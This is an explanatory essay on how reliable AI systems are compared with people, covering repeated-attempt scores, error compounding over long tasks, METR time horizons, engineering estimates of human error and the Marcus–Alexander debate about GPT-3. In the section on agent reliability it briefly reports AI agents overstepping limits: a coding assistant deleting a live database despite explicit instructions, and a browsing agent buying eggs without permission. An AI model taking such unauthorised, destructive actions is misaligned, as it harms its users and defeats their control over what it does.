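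The raters' 90.8% is a score on one attempt, so it can't be compared directly with the models' 85.8% on family pass^4. Faisal reports no human score on family pass^4, and that score would depend on how people's errors were distributed. People would get through only 21% of the families without a mistake if their errors fell at random at the single-attempt rate, but about 91% if the errors came from a few families that a person always got wrong. The models' 85.8% falls between these estimates, so the exam doesn't show whether the median person is more consistent than the best models.

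Giving people the same repeated test would also be awkward, because a person who has just counted the mugs will remember the answer, whereas a model starts each try with no memory of the last one. Researchers would have to wait weeks between tries or write many more variations. Until someone does this, the exam can show only that models fall short of the standard for such easy questions, which is a right answer every time.

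### Errors over a long task

Many jobs take a long series of steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. This is the same formula as for pass^k, with different steps in place of repeated tries.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
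|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A person who reads that a system is 99% accurate may not expect it to fail most jobs that take 100 steps. Rojas similarly warns, in discussing Humanity's First Exam, that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on one try could fail most multi-step tasks. The arithmetic is right, since the chance of finishing without an error falls below half at 17 steps with 96% accuracy and at 35 steps with 98%. But those percentages come from questions chosen because they were troublesome, and the steps of an ordinary office task may be easier.

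The formula also assumes that nobody corrects errors. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of error on each step but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Its rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. People constantly depend on this kind of correction. A bookkeeper who mistypes a number will often find out when the totals don't match, so the rate of typing errors is a poor guide to how many end up in the accounts.

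The other assumption is that errors are independent. Fixed would complete a job of any length that avoided its five weak points and fail every job that included one. A manager who knew only its 95% average would overestimate its chances on jobs that included a weak point and underestimate them on the rest.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, specifies a success rate when it reports how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model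 with a four-hour horizon may take much less than four hours on a task of that length.

In late 2025 METR published estimates for two models that newer ones have since replaced, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if errors came at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 52 min |

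Claude Opus 4.5 was far ahead at a 50% success rate but slightly behind at 80%, though METR's margins of error are wide and a difference of five minutes means little. The gap between each model's own 50% and 80% results is larger than the gap between the models. "Nearly five hours" and "under half an hour" are both correct answers to how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 could handle, depending on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%.

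The last column is a calculation from the 50% figures, not a METR result. If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its success rate would fall as tasks got longer, as in the table of steps, and its 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. Both models' actual 80% horizons were shorter, so length alone doesn't explain their failures. They failed at some short tasks, presumably because something in those tasks was hard for them, and succeeded at some much longer ones.

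A 50% horizon is useful for tracking progress, and for a programmer who can quickly see whether the result works and discard it if it doesn't. An employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised would find even 80% much too low. But a 99.9% horizon would be very hard to estimate from a few hundred tasks, because a model that reliable would fail at one or none of them.

### What else reliability includes

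All these measures count successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this is too narrow for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as editing files or buying things. In one of their two examples from 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. In the other, OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for $31.43 without permission after a journalist asked it to find cheap ones. On a benchmark, each would count as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted table.

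In a preprint, researchers looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four concerns common to all of them. They turned these into twelve metrics and tested AI agents on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, summarizes the preprint and describes the results on each.

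| Dimension | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75% |
| Robustness (3 metrics) | Does it cope when conditions change? | Most agents coped with technical faults but did substantially worse when the instructions were reworded |
| Predictability (3 metrics) | Does its stated confidence match its results? | The weakest dimension overall |
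| Safety (2 metrics) | How bad are its failures? | Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges remained common |

The metrics are meant to be separate from accuracy. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, even if they all fail. Fixed would get a perfect score and Random would not, although their accuracy is the same. Another consistency metric compares the order of an agent's actions across runs. An agent that fills orders might sometimes check the stock before charging the customer's card and sometimes afterwards. Both sequences work if nothing goes wrong, but if a fault stops the agent after it charges the card and before it checks the stock, the customer may have paid for something that isn't there.

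The researchers measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. If rewording the instructions lowers its accuracy from 80% to 60%, it scores 0.75. For one of the predictability metrics, they pair every success with every failure and measure how often the agent reported more confidence in the success. Guessing would give 50%, and on one of the two benchmarks most models did no better than that. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to work alone and call in a person when it is unsure.

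The preprint of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) covers 15, and also found that models had become far more capable over about two years but only slightly more reliable. The largest gaps were in consistency and predictability. Bigger models tended to be more robust and better calibrated, but were sometimes less consistent, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

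The preprint dates from February 2026, so its percentages are already old. Rabanser and colleagues also call their findings tentative and give reasons they might be wrong about reliability holding back the use of agents. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running the experiments. Reliability may also be improving fast, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt that the trend will continue this way, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

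The remaining reason is that accuracy could become so high that the pattern of failures stops mattering. I think this is the most important of the three, and it is right for many uses. If Random made one error in 100,000 answers instead of one in 20, the insurance company would have little reason to prefer Fixed. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but think that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate.

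### How many clean trials would be enough?

An ordinary benchmark can't show that a system is that accurate. A system that errs once in 200 questions has a 61% chance of a perfect score on a 100-question test, and one that errs once in 20,000 has a 99.5% chance. Both could easily tie with a person who had a perfect score, although the first errs a hundred times as often.

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for judging what a perfect record shows. Suppose a system's true failure rate is *p*. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

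(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of that length.

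A perfect score on 100 questions is evidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Claude Opus 5's 20 perfect attempts at Mercor's accounting tasks are consistent with a failure rate of about one in seven. To show a failure rate under 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total, with no other failures. To demonstrate the accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work, a tester would need between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure.

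The trials also have to resemble the system's actual work. Running the same 100 questions 300 times produces 30,000 trials, but they measure only how the system does on those questions. Fixed could pass all 30,000 if none of the questions were about floods. The accounting result has the same limit because its 20 attempts covered only four tasks.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system avoids the rarest and worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead work out how each component could fail, estimate how likely that is, and add backups where the risk is too high. They can do this because they understand the components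 well, but nobody yet understands how a large language model works inside well enough to do the same.

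## How often do people fail at the same kinds of task?

Nobody understands the human brain or AI systems well enough to calculate how often they will fail, yet people fly airliners and perform surgery with very few disasters. *Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022) argues from this record that AI has a long way to go. Benchmarks measure a system's average performance, but a job such as driving requires it to match people's worst-case performance, which is extremely good. The opposing view is that people get basic tasks wrong surprisingly often, and that discussions of AI tend to compare it with an ideal person who doesn't. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Vance is concerned with how often people cause disasters, while the opposing view is about how often they make small mistakes.

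### Counting disasters

To get a failure rate, Vance divides the number of disasters by a rough guess at how many chances people had to cause one.

| Activity | Disasters | Chances to cause one | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the US | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Flying airliners | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | 1 in 1 billion |
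| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |
| Serving at McDonald's | About 10 racist outbursts a year, with 70 million customers a day | 1 per customer | 1 in 2.5 billion |

Vance compares these rates with the AI models of 2022. The best of them read handwritten digits with about 99.9% accuracy, and Redwood Research had reached about 99.997% in a text-generation project. That is three failures in 100,000, so by that measure drivers are about 300,000 times as reliable.

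The comparison is uneven because it counts every digit a model misreads as a failure, but counts a road sign a driver misreads only if somebody dies. Commenters on Vance's essay objected that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with another decision. Suppose one driving decision in 1,000 is wrong. At 100 decisions per mile, drivers would make a wrong decision every ten miles, and the death rate would imply that only one wrong decision in 10 million kills anybody. Vance's figures don't show whether drivers make wrong decisions this often or hardly ever.

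The guesses about the number of chances to fail matter less, because even if drivers made ten such decisions per mile instead of 100, their failure rate would be one in a billion, still far too low for an ordinary benchmark to establish. "Worst-case" is a slightly misleading name for this kind of reliability, since the driving figure is an average over all drivers, including drunk ones.

### Counting slips

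People do much worse in studies that count every mistake. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reviews research on human error in writing, programming and spreadsheets, and finds similar rates in all three. People are 99.5% to 99.8% accurate in mechanical actions, such as typing a word or pointing at the right cell. When they have to think, as in writing a sentence, a line of code or a formula, they are 95% to 98% accurate. Accuracy for whole documents is 0%, because any document of reasonable length contains at least one spelling or grammar mistake.

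The chance of an error grows with each formula in a spreadsheet, as it does with each step of a long task, but people underestimate how fast. If each formula has a 5% chance of being wrong, many people guess that the whole spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error, but with just ten separate formulas the chance is already 40%. Panko adds that people are unaware of most of their errors and overestimate their own accuracy. This may be one reason they expect so much of the imaginary person they compare with an AI system.

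### How engineers estimate human error

Human reliability analysis is the engineering discipline that estimates how often people make mistakes. Nuclear power stations need these estimates because a risk assessment that covers the pumps and valves but leaves out the operators would be badly incomplete. The field's basic quantity is the human error probability, the chance that a person will get a particular action wrong under particular conditions.

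The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. The psychologist Alan Swain introduced it in 1962 and spent the following years collecting data with his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories, mainly on the assembly of nuclear weapons (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). He later adapted the method to power stations. An analyst divides a job into single actions, looks up the probability of error for each in a table, adjusts it for the conditions, allows for the chance that somebody will catch the error, and combines the results.

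Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft of the handbook for the method, give estimates for trained staff that include these:

| Error | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misreading a dial | 3 in 1,000 |
| Choosing the wrong control from an identical group with labels | 3 in 1,000 |
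| Misreading a graph | 1 in 100 |
| Getting simple arithmetic wrong | 1 in 100 |
| Not noticing that an instrument has jammed, with no sign of it | 1 in 10 |
| Not using a checklist properly, such as ticking off several steps at once | 1 in 2 |

These figures assume a comfortable level of stress. Boredom doubles them. Moderately high stress, as when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, doubles them for step-by-step work and multiplies them by five for work in which the operator has to keep responding to changes. At five times the usual rate, an operator would misread a dial about 1.5% of the time. For someone with less than six months in the job, the multipliers for moderately high stress rise to four and ten. For extreme stress, Swain and Guttmann instead assume that people get any action wrong one time in four. They base this on two military studies, one of bomber crews who had survived in-flight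 emergencies and one of soldiers whom researchers had tricked into believing they were in danger or had endangered others.

SPAR-H, a simpler method derived from THERP, also multiplies the chance of error when someone is less fit for duty. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, list the multiplier as five for someone whose fitness is "degraded", which would cover a tired operator. SPAR-H starts from a 1% chance of error for a diagnosis, so a tired operator would get one in 20 diagnoses wrong. SPAR-H treats failure as certain for someone unfit for duty.

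The equipment can matter more than the person's condition. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator turns a control the wrong way once in 2,000 times. If the control works in the opposite direction from what people expect, the estimate rises to one in 20, and to one in two if the operator is also under high stress. It is hard to give a single human error rate for turning a control, because the same person could be a thousand times less reliable with a badly designed control and under high stress.

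Such numbers may be unreliable, because serious accidents at nuclear plants are rare and analysts, with little to count, often rely on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on how well people in nuclear plants check one another's work, so they extrapolated from factory inspectors and their own experience in weapons production. They give each estimate a wide range, which for the dial runs from one error in 1,000 to one in 100. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since compiled more data from simulators, experiments and the records of other industries.

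The rough size of the figures has some independent support. Kelly and Boring estimate that ordinary human performance produces between one error in 100 and one in 1,000, and exceptionally good performance between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Panko's rate for mechanical actions, two to five errors in 1,000, falls within the ordinary range, and the rate for formulas is somewhat worse. All of these rates are far higher than one in 10 billion.

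### Why so few slips become disasters

Most slips have no consequences, or someone corrects them in time. Panko describes a study in which students solving mathematical problems corrected many of their own errors as they worked. They found some because they suspected something was wrong, and others by rechecking their work as a precaution. At work, colleagues, alarms and automatic safety systems catch some of the errors that people don't correct themselves.

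People are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. According to Panko, proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce a real word. A software inspector working alone finds 40% to 60% of the errors in a program, and a group finds 70% to 80%. Swain and Guttmann assume that someone checking a colleague's work in a nuclear plant misses 10% of errors with a written list to follow and 20% without one.

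Even an imperfect check helps a great deal. Suppose a worker makes 1,000 slips in 100,000 actions, a rate of 1%, and a checker catches 90% of them. That leaves 100, or 0.1%. A second checker who also catches 90% would leave ten, or 0.01%, but only if the two checks fail independently. If the first checker missed the 100 slips because they are hard to see, the second will probably miss many of them too.

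THERP has formulas for the chance that a second checker misses an error that the first checker has already missed. Under "high dependence", that chance is (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is the chance that the second checker would normally miss an error. If *p* is 10%, the result is 55%.

| Dependence between the checks | Second checker misses | Errors left in 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 |
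| Low | 15% | 15 |
| Moderate | 23% | 23 |
| High | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 100% | 100 |

Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence between checkers in routine checks and giving no credit for a third checker, because later checkers don't expect to find anything and may see the task as "make-work". They cite an experiment in an electronics plant where the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two found about 15% more each, or about 75% in total. Three independent inspections at the first one's rate would have found 83%. After the sixth, further inspections found essentially nothing. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so ordinary checks are probably less effective.

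Two people can also end up doing only one check. At an assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a worker should fasten a part, then watch the meter on the wrench over the worker's shoulder. On paper, this procedure would catch 90% of errors. But the inspector asked the worker for the correct figure instead of looking it up, and the worker tightened the part while looking back at the inspector, who eventually said it was fine.

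Kelly and Boring's course includes a more serious case from 1991. A physicist preparing a cancer patient's radiation treatment picked up another patient's chart and programmed the machine from it. The physicist and a doctor then checked the machine's printout against the same chart, so the two matched. They discovered the mistake only after the treatment had started, when an observer asked how long it would take and the physicist and doctor gave very different answers. The patient's lips received an unintended dose of radiation, though the hospital reported no ill effects. The observer's question was a better check than the official one because it didn't depend on the chart.

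Noticing a slip doesn't always prevent harm, either. In another of the course's cases, the operator of a radiotherapy machine typed the letter for X-rays instead of the one for an electron beam, noticed, and corrected it. The designers had not anticipated anyone changing the setting that way. The machine delivered an enormous overdose, and the patient died four months later.

Cases like this are rare enough that both sides of the original argument can be right. A person may get one action in 100 wrong while the whole system of people, procedures and equipment fails once in many millions. One commenter on Vance's essay made this point about surgery, which used to be much deadlier and became safer through better tools, procedures and training. Another replied that if people can use those procedures and AI systems can't, people are still the more reliable choice, whether or not the reliability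 is inherent in them. That reply is sound advice for a hospital deciding who should operate, but it doesn't support the claim that individual human decisions fail only once in billions.

### Comparing like with like

A person's raw error rate should be compared with an AI system's raw error rate, and a checked human process with a checked AI process. Comparing unchecked work on one side with checked work on the other can unfairly favor either people or AI.

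Suppose a clerk makes a mistake on 1% of forms and a colleague catches 90% of the mistakes, so that 0.1% of forms go out wrong. A company offers an AI system that makes mistakes on 0.5% of forms. The company could truthfully advertise that the system makes half as many mistakes as a person. But if the office replaced both the clerk and the colleague with the system, five times as many forms would go out wrong. If the office replaced only the clerk, and the colleague still caught 90% of mistakes, 0.05% of forms would go out wrong, half as many as before.

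That last figure assumes the colleague catches the system's mistakes as often as the clerk's. Swain and Guttmann warn that a checker who believes an operator is reliable tends to miss errors, even obvious ones. A colleague who had watched the AI system fill in hundreds of forms correctly might start to catch only half of its mistakes. Then 0.25% of forms would go out wrong, which is more than under the original arrangement. The colleague would have to catch 80% of the system's mistakes to match the original error rate.

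The office could use a second AI system as the checker, but the two systems might make the same mistakes. If the insurance company checked Fixed, which always gets flood questions wrong, with another copy of Fixed, the copy would approve every wrong answer about floods. A different system, or an employee who knew about floods, might catch most of them, even with a lower overall score than Fixed.

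Most existing human baselines score work that no one else has reviewed. Mercor's accountants, for example, had no colleague to check their work, so their scores can fairly be compared with a model's unreviewed attempt.

### Testing the same person again

Benchmarks rarely test the same person repeatedly on the same task, which is how pass^k is measured for AI systems. Human baselines therefore show how often people fail, but not whether the same person would fail again.

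Swain and Guttmann give estimates, not experimental results, for one such case. An operator walks around a plant once a day without a checklist, and a valve is in the wrong position with nothing to indicate it. They put the chance of missing it at 90% on the first day, 95% on the second, 97.5% on the third, 99% on the fourth, and 99.9% on each day after that. Multiplied together, these give about an 80% chance that the operator will miss the valve for 30 days in a row. If the daily chance of missing it stayed at 90%, the 30-day chance would be only 4%.

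On this task, they expect a person to behave much more like Fixed than like Random, because someone who has missed the valve once gets used to how it looks. For similar reasons, they give little or no credit for people checking their own work.

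## If some people fail in the same way, does the AI's failure still count?

People make so many mistakes that almost any error an AI system makes probably has a human precedent. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the writer Scott Alexander publicly debated what such precedents prove. Their main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that continued whatever text a user typed, sometimes absurdly. Marcus took the absurd continuations as a sign that the system had no understanding of the world. Alexander replied that a five-year-old gets the same kind of question wrong.

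### The argument over GPT-3

Marcus and Ernest Davis collected prompts that GPT-2 or GPT-3 had continued badly. In one, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was now dead. In *My Bet*, Alexander tried 15 of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. By his marking, it got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strict he was, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on the original GPT-3's failures. He expected larger models to keep fixing such errors.

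In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the answers had improved but saw no reason to think that GPT-3 had gained a model of the world, meaning an internal picture of how people and objects behave. He thought a system without one is imitating text, so it will fail again as soon as somebody finds a new question. He wrote that the core problem was that these systems "aren't stable or trustworthy", and offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he thought they would succeed.

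Davis also noticed a flaw in Alexander's test, which covered only prompts that earlier versions had failed. Suppose a system gives a good answer 60% of the time, at random. If it is retested only on its failures, it will get about 60% of them right and seem to have improved, although nothing about it has changed. The retest would also miss any questions that the system used to get right and now gets wrong. When Davis ran the full set of questions from an article that he and Marcus had written about GPT-3, he found a smaller improvement and some answers that had gotten worse.

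In a second reply, Alexander addressed the idea that a system which makes mistakes no person would make must be unable to model the world. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. He doesn't give the number of questions, but the percentages fit 11 and 9.5 out of the 15 prompts in his first essay. One child's answers to so few questions can't establish how five-year-olds compare with GPT-3 in general, but Alexander needed only one person who fails some of the questions and whom nobody would describe as having no model of the world.

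His other examples vary in quality. He predicted that people would do badly on the questions while dreaming, and pointed out that researchers have managed to question sleepers during their dreams, but he never ran the test. His evidence was one of his own dreams, in which his bride failed to turn up and he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests. For people who are awake, he cited Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, which argues that most adults make or overlook GPT-like mistakes unless they are paying close attention. He also quoted an anonymous forum post about people with low IQ, which is not evidence of anything, and admitted that he couldn't confirm who wrote it.

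The Soviet psychologist Luria told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander took this as a sign that people learn abstract reasoning from their culture. But the man added that he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear. He may have been able to draw the conclusion but had no reason to trust Luria's premises.

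### How the forecasts have turned out

Alexander ended with five forecasts.

| Forecast | His confidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model will be significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | The models are far better, but the wording leaves the verdict to Marcus |
| Before 2030, a language model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Partly true |
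| The first system that most people accept as AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| It will also do without the hand-built symbolic reasoning that Marcus recommends | 66% | Open |
| It will also need no other major new idea | 40% | Open |

Alexander's example of what would satisfy the second forecast was a model that could beat a ten-year-old on Marcus's kind of question. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly, and models generally did well at vocabulary and sentences. But every model scored close to chance at mental rotation, which means recognising a shape that has been turned.

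Marcus's questions were in words, so the rotation result doesn't count against Alexander. The best models now outscore adults on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, and a ten-year-old probably wouldn't beat them on questions about grape juice. It is harder to grant that they make "few or no embarrassing errors", because most of the models that Wunderlich tested in early 2026 recommended walking to the car wash every time.

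Marcus also made a forecast, writing that he would be very surprised if GPT-4 didn't share GPT-3's lack of reliability. This has held true well beyond GPT-4, since Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved far less than capability. His claim that language models are inherently weak at understanding the physical world has held up less well, at least for the kind of question he asked in 2020.

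### What the five-year-old refutes

The child is a counterexample to the general rule that anyone who fails these questions has no model of the world. She failed about four of them, but she presumably knows where her toys are and what happens if she lets go of a cup.

The fact that some people fail in the same way doesn't show that GPT-3 had a model of the world. A parrot and a tired accountant might both fail to add up a column of figures, but the accountant's failure is no evidence that the parrot can add. The human failures show only that Marcus would need more than GPT-3's failure itself to make his case, such as evidence of how often it fails or what its errors have in common.

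An AI system's mistakes can be a reason to keep it out of a job even if people make the same ones. People often argue otherwise by pointing to a child who fails in the same way.

### Ten people and ten questions

Suppose ten people take a test of ten questions. The first person gets only question 1 wrong, the second gets only question 2 wrong, and so on up to the tenth. Each scores 90%, so the median person does too. An AI system then takes the test and gets all ten questions wrong.

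The system scores zero. Yet it fully meets claim (b), the lowest-performer baseline, because for each question, at least one person also got it wrong.

The reason is that (b) pools everybody's mistakes. If *F*<sub>1</sub> is the set of questions that the first person fails, *F*<sub>2</sub> the set that the second person fails, and *S* the set that the system fails, then (b) requires only that

*S* ⊆ *F*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *F*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *F*<sub>*n*</sub>

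The right-hand side contains every question that at least one of the *n* people fails. Adding another person can make it larger but never smaller, so the standard gets easier to meet as the comparison group grows. If each person has a chance *e* of failing any question, independently of the others, the expected share of questions that somebody fails is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person gets 99% of questions right and their mistakes are independent, at least one person will get about 10% of the questions wrong in a group of ten, 63% in a group of a hundred and more than 99.99% in a group of a thousand. Excusing an AI's failure whenever anyone in a group of a thousand fails on the same question would therefore excuse almost every failure.

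Matching the median person's score doesn't establish (b) either. If we add an eleventh question that all ten people get right, each of them scores 10 out of 11. A second system that gets only the eleventh question wrong also scores 10 out of 11, so it ties with the median person even though none of the ten people made its mistake.

Real results can come close to the first example. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, or MoCA, is a 30-point test that doctors use to screen for dementia, and *Montreal Cognitive Assessment test* gives results for about 400 employed people in South Africa. They averaged about 15.6 out of 19 on the parts that test drawing, reasoning, attention and language. About 31% failed to copy a cube, and 70% failed to repeat one of the two sentences correctly. Only one person failed the easiest attention task, tapping whenever a certain letter comes up, and everyone named the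 lion. A system that could only name a lion would score 1 out of 19, even though at least one employee had made each of its mistakes.

Pooling people's successes distorts a comparison in the opposite direction. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people solve the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for changing patterns of coloured squares. It distinguishes the average score of paid online workers from whether any human can solve a given puzzle. If ten people each solved a different one of ten puzzles, each would score 10%, but humans could be said to solve them all. A critic who expected an AI system to solve all ten would be comparing it with ten people combined.

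### Ability and performance on the day

H-ARC distinguishes competence, what people can do in principle, from performance, what they do on a particular test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form and has slipped, whereas a person who doesn't understand a sentence in Mandarin usually doesn't know Mandarin.

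Psychologists test whether a failure comes from a missing ability or from an obstacle to using it by removing the obstacle and watching whether the failure goes away. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When they watch a puppet show, which requires no grasping, they stare longer at objects that float in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure made it more likely that he lacked the ability.

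Firestone asks researchers to treat machines the same way. One image-recognition program made a seemingly inhuman error when it confidently labelled a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. It had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "grey bars on a swirly background". Zhou and Firestone gave people such patterns with a short list of the program's labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", and their choices agreed with the program's more often than chance would predict. Limited answer choices do not explain other failures. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but remained at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same, a task with only two possible answers. Firestone concludes that the networks really lacked something people have.

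Language models face obstacles of their own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Lampinen's observation that people in experiments often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get the question without that preparation. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of a study by Hu and Frank of fairly small language models. The probabilities the models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did poorly when the researchers asked them for a judgement.

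Alexander found something similar with one of Marcus's prompts, in which a person leaves keys in a pub and goes home. GPT-3 continued "My keys are now" with "in my purse". Alexander thought that most people who write "now" there mean that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3's answer was on the table in the bar.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that the distinction between performance and competence works in both directions. A student can pass by cheating without knowing the subject, or know it and fail out of anxiety. Psychologists allow for both in people, but researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes rather than failures. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes another bias, "anthropofabulation", which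 means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

Mitchell's own group found errors of both kinds on a simpler version of the ARC puzzles. When models produced the right pattern from a text version of the puzzle, they gave the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for people, so some of their successes were partly due to luck or a shortcut. When the models worked from images, they sometimes gave the right rule but got the pattern wrong because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

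Anyone who blames a failure on test conditions should have to change the suspected condition and show that the failure disappears. That is enough to settle a dispute about what the system can do, but anyone deciding whether to use it must also ask whether the conditions under which it succeeds will be present in actual use. If a model reads insurance forms correctly only after seeing three worked examples, a company can put three examples in every request, but it can't expect customers to do the same when they type a question into a chatbot.

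### Giving an AI system a test for dementia

Some researchers have compared AI systems with people by giving the systems tests doctors give to patients. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave the MoCA to five chatbots in *Age against the machine*, a paper in the Christmas issue of the medical journal *BMJ*. The chatbots got the same instructions as patients, but in writing, and could draw with typed characters instead of a pencil. A score of 26 or more out of 30 counts as normal.

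| Points | ChatGPT 4o | ChatGPT 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (out of 30) | 26 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 16 |
| Joining numbers and letters in order (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing a clock (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalling five words (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving the time and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The researchers concluded that all but ChatGPT 4o showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that "older" chatbots did worse, as older patients do. But they wrote that such terms were only a metaphor. According to Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*, Dayan later complained that many critics had taken the framing too literally.

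The word "decline" is misleading even as a metaphor. The older chatbots in this study are simply those their makers released earlier, and nothing suggests that Gemini 1.0 used to score higher than 16. Researchers would have to test the same system more than once to find a decline, and Sterling and Daneshjou criticised the study for not doing so.

The verdict that ChatGPT 4 and Claude were impaired also depended on one question. Each lost two points for not saying where it was, which has a clear answer for a patient in a clinic but hardly any for a chatbot. Claude answered that the place and city depended on where the user was. That is a sensible reply from software that runs in a data centre, although the researchers compare it to a habit of patients with dementia. With those two points, both chatbots would have scored 27 and counted as normal.

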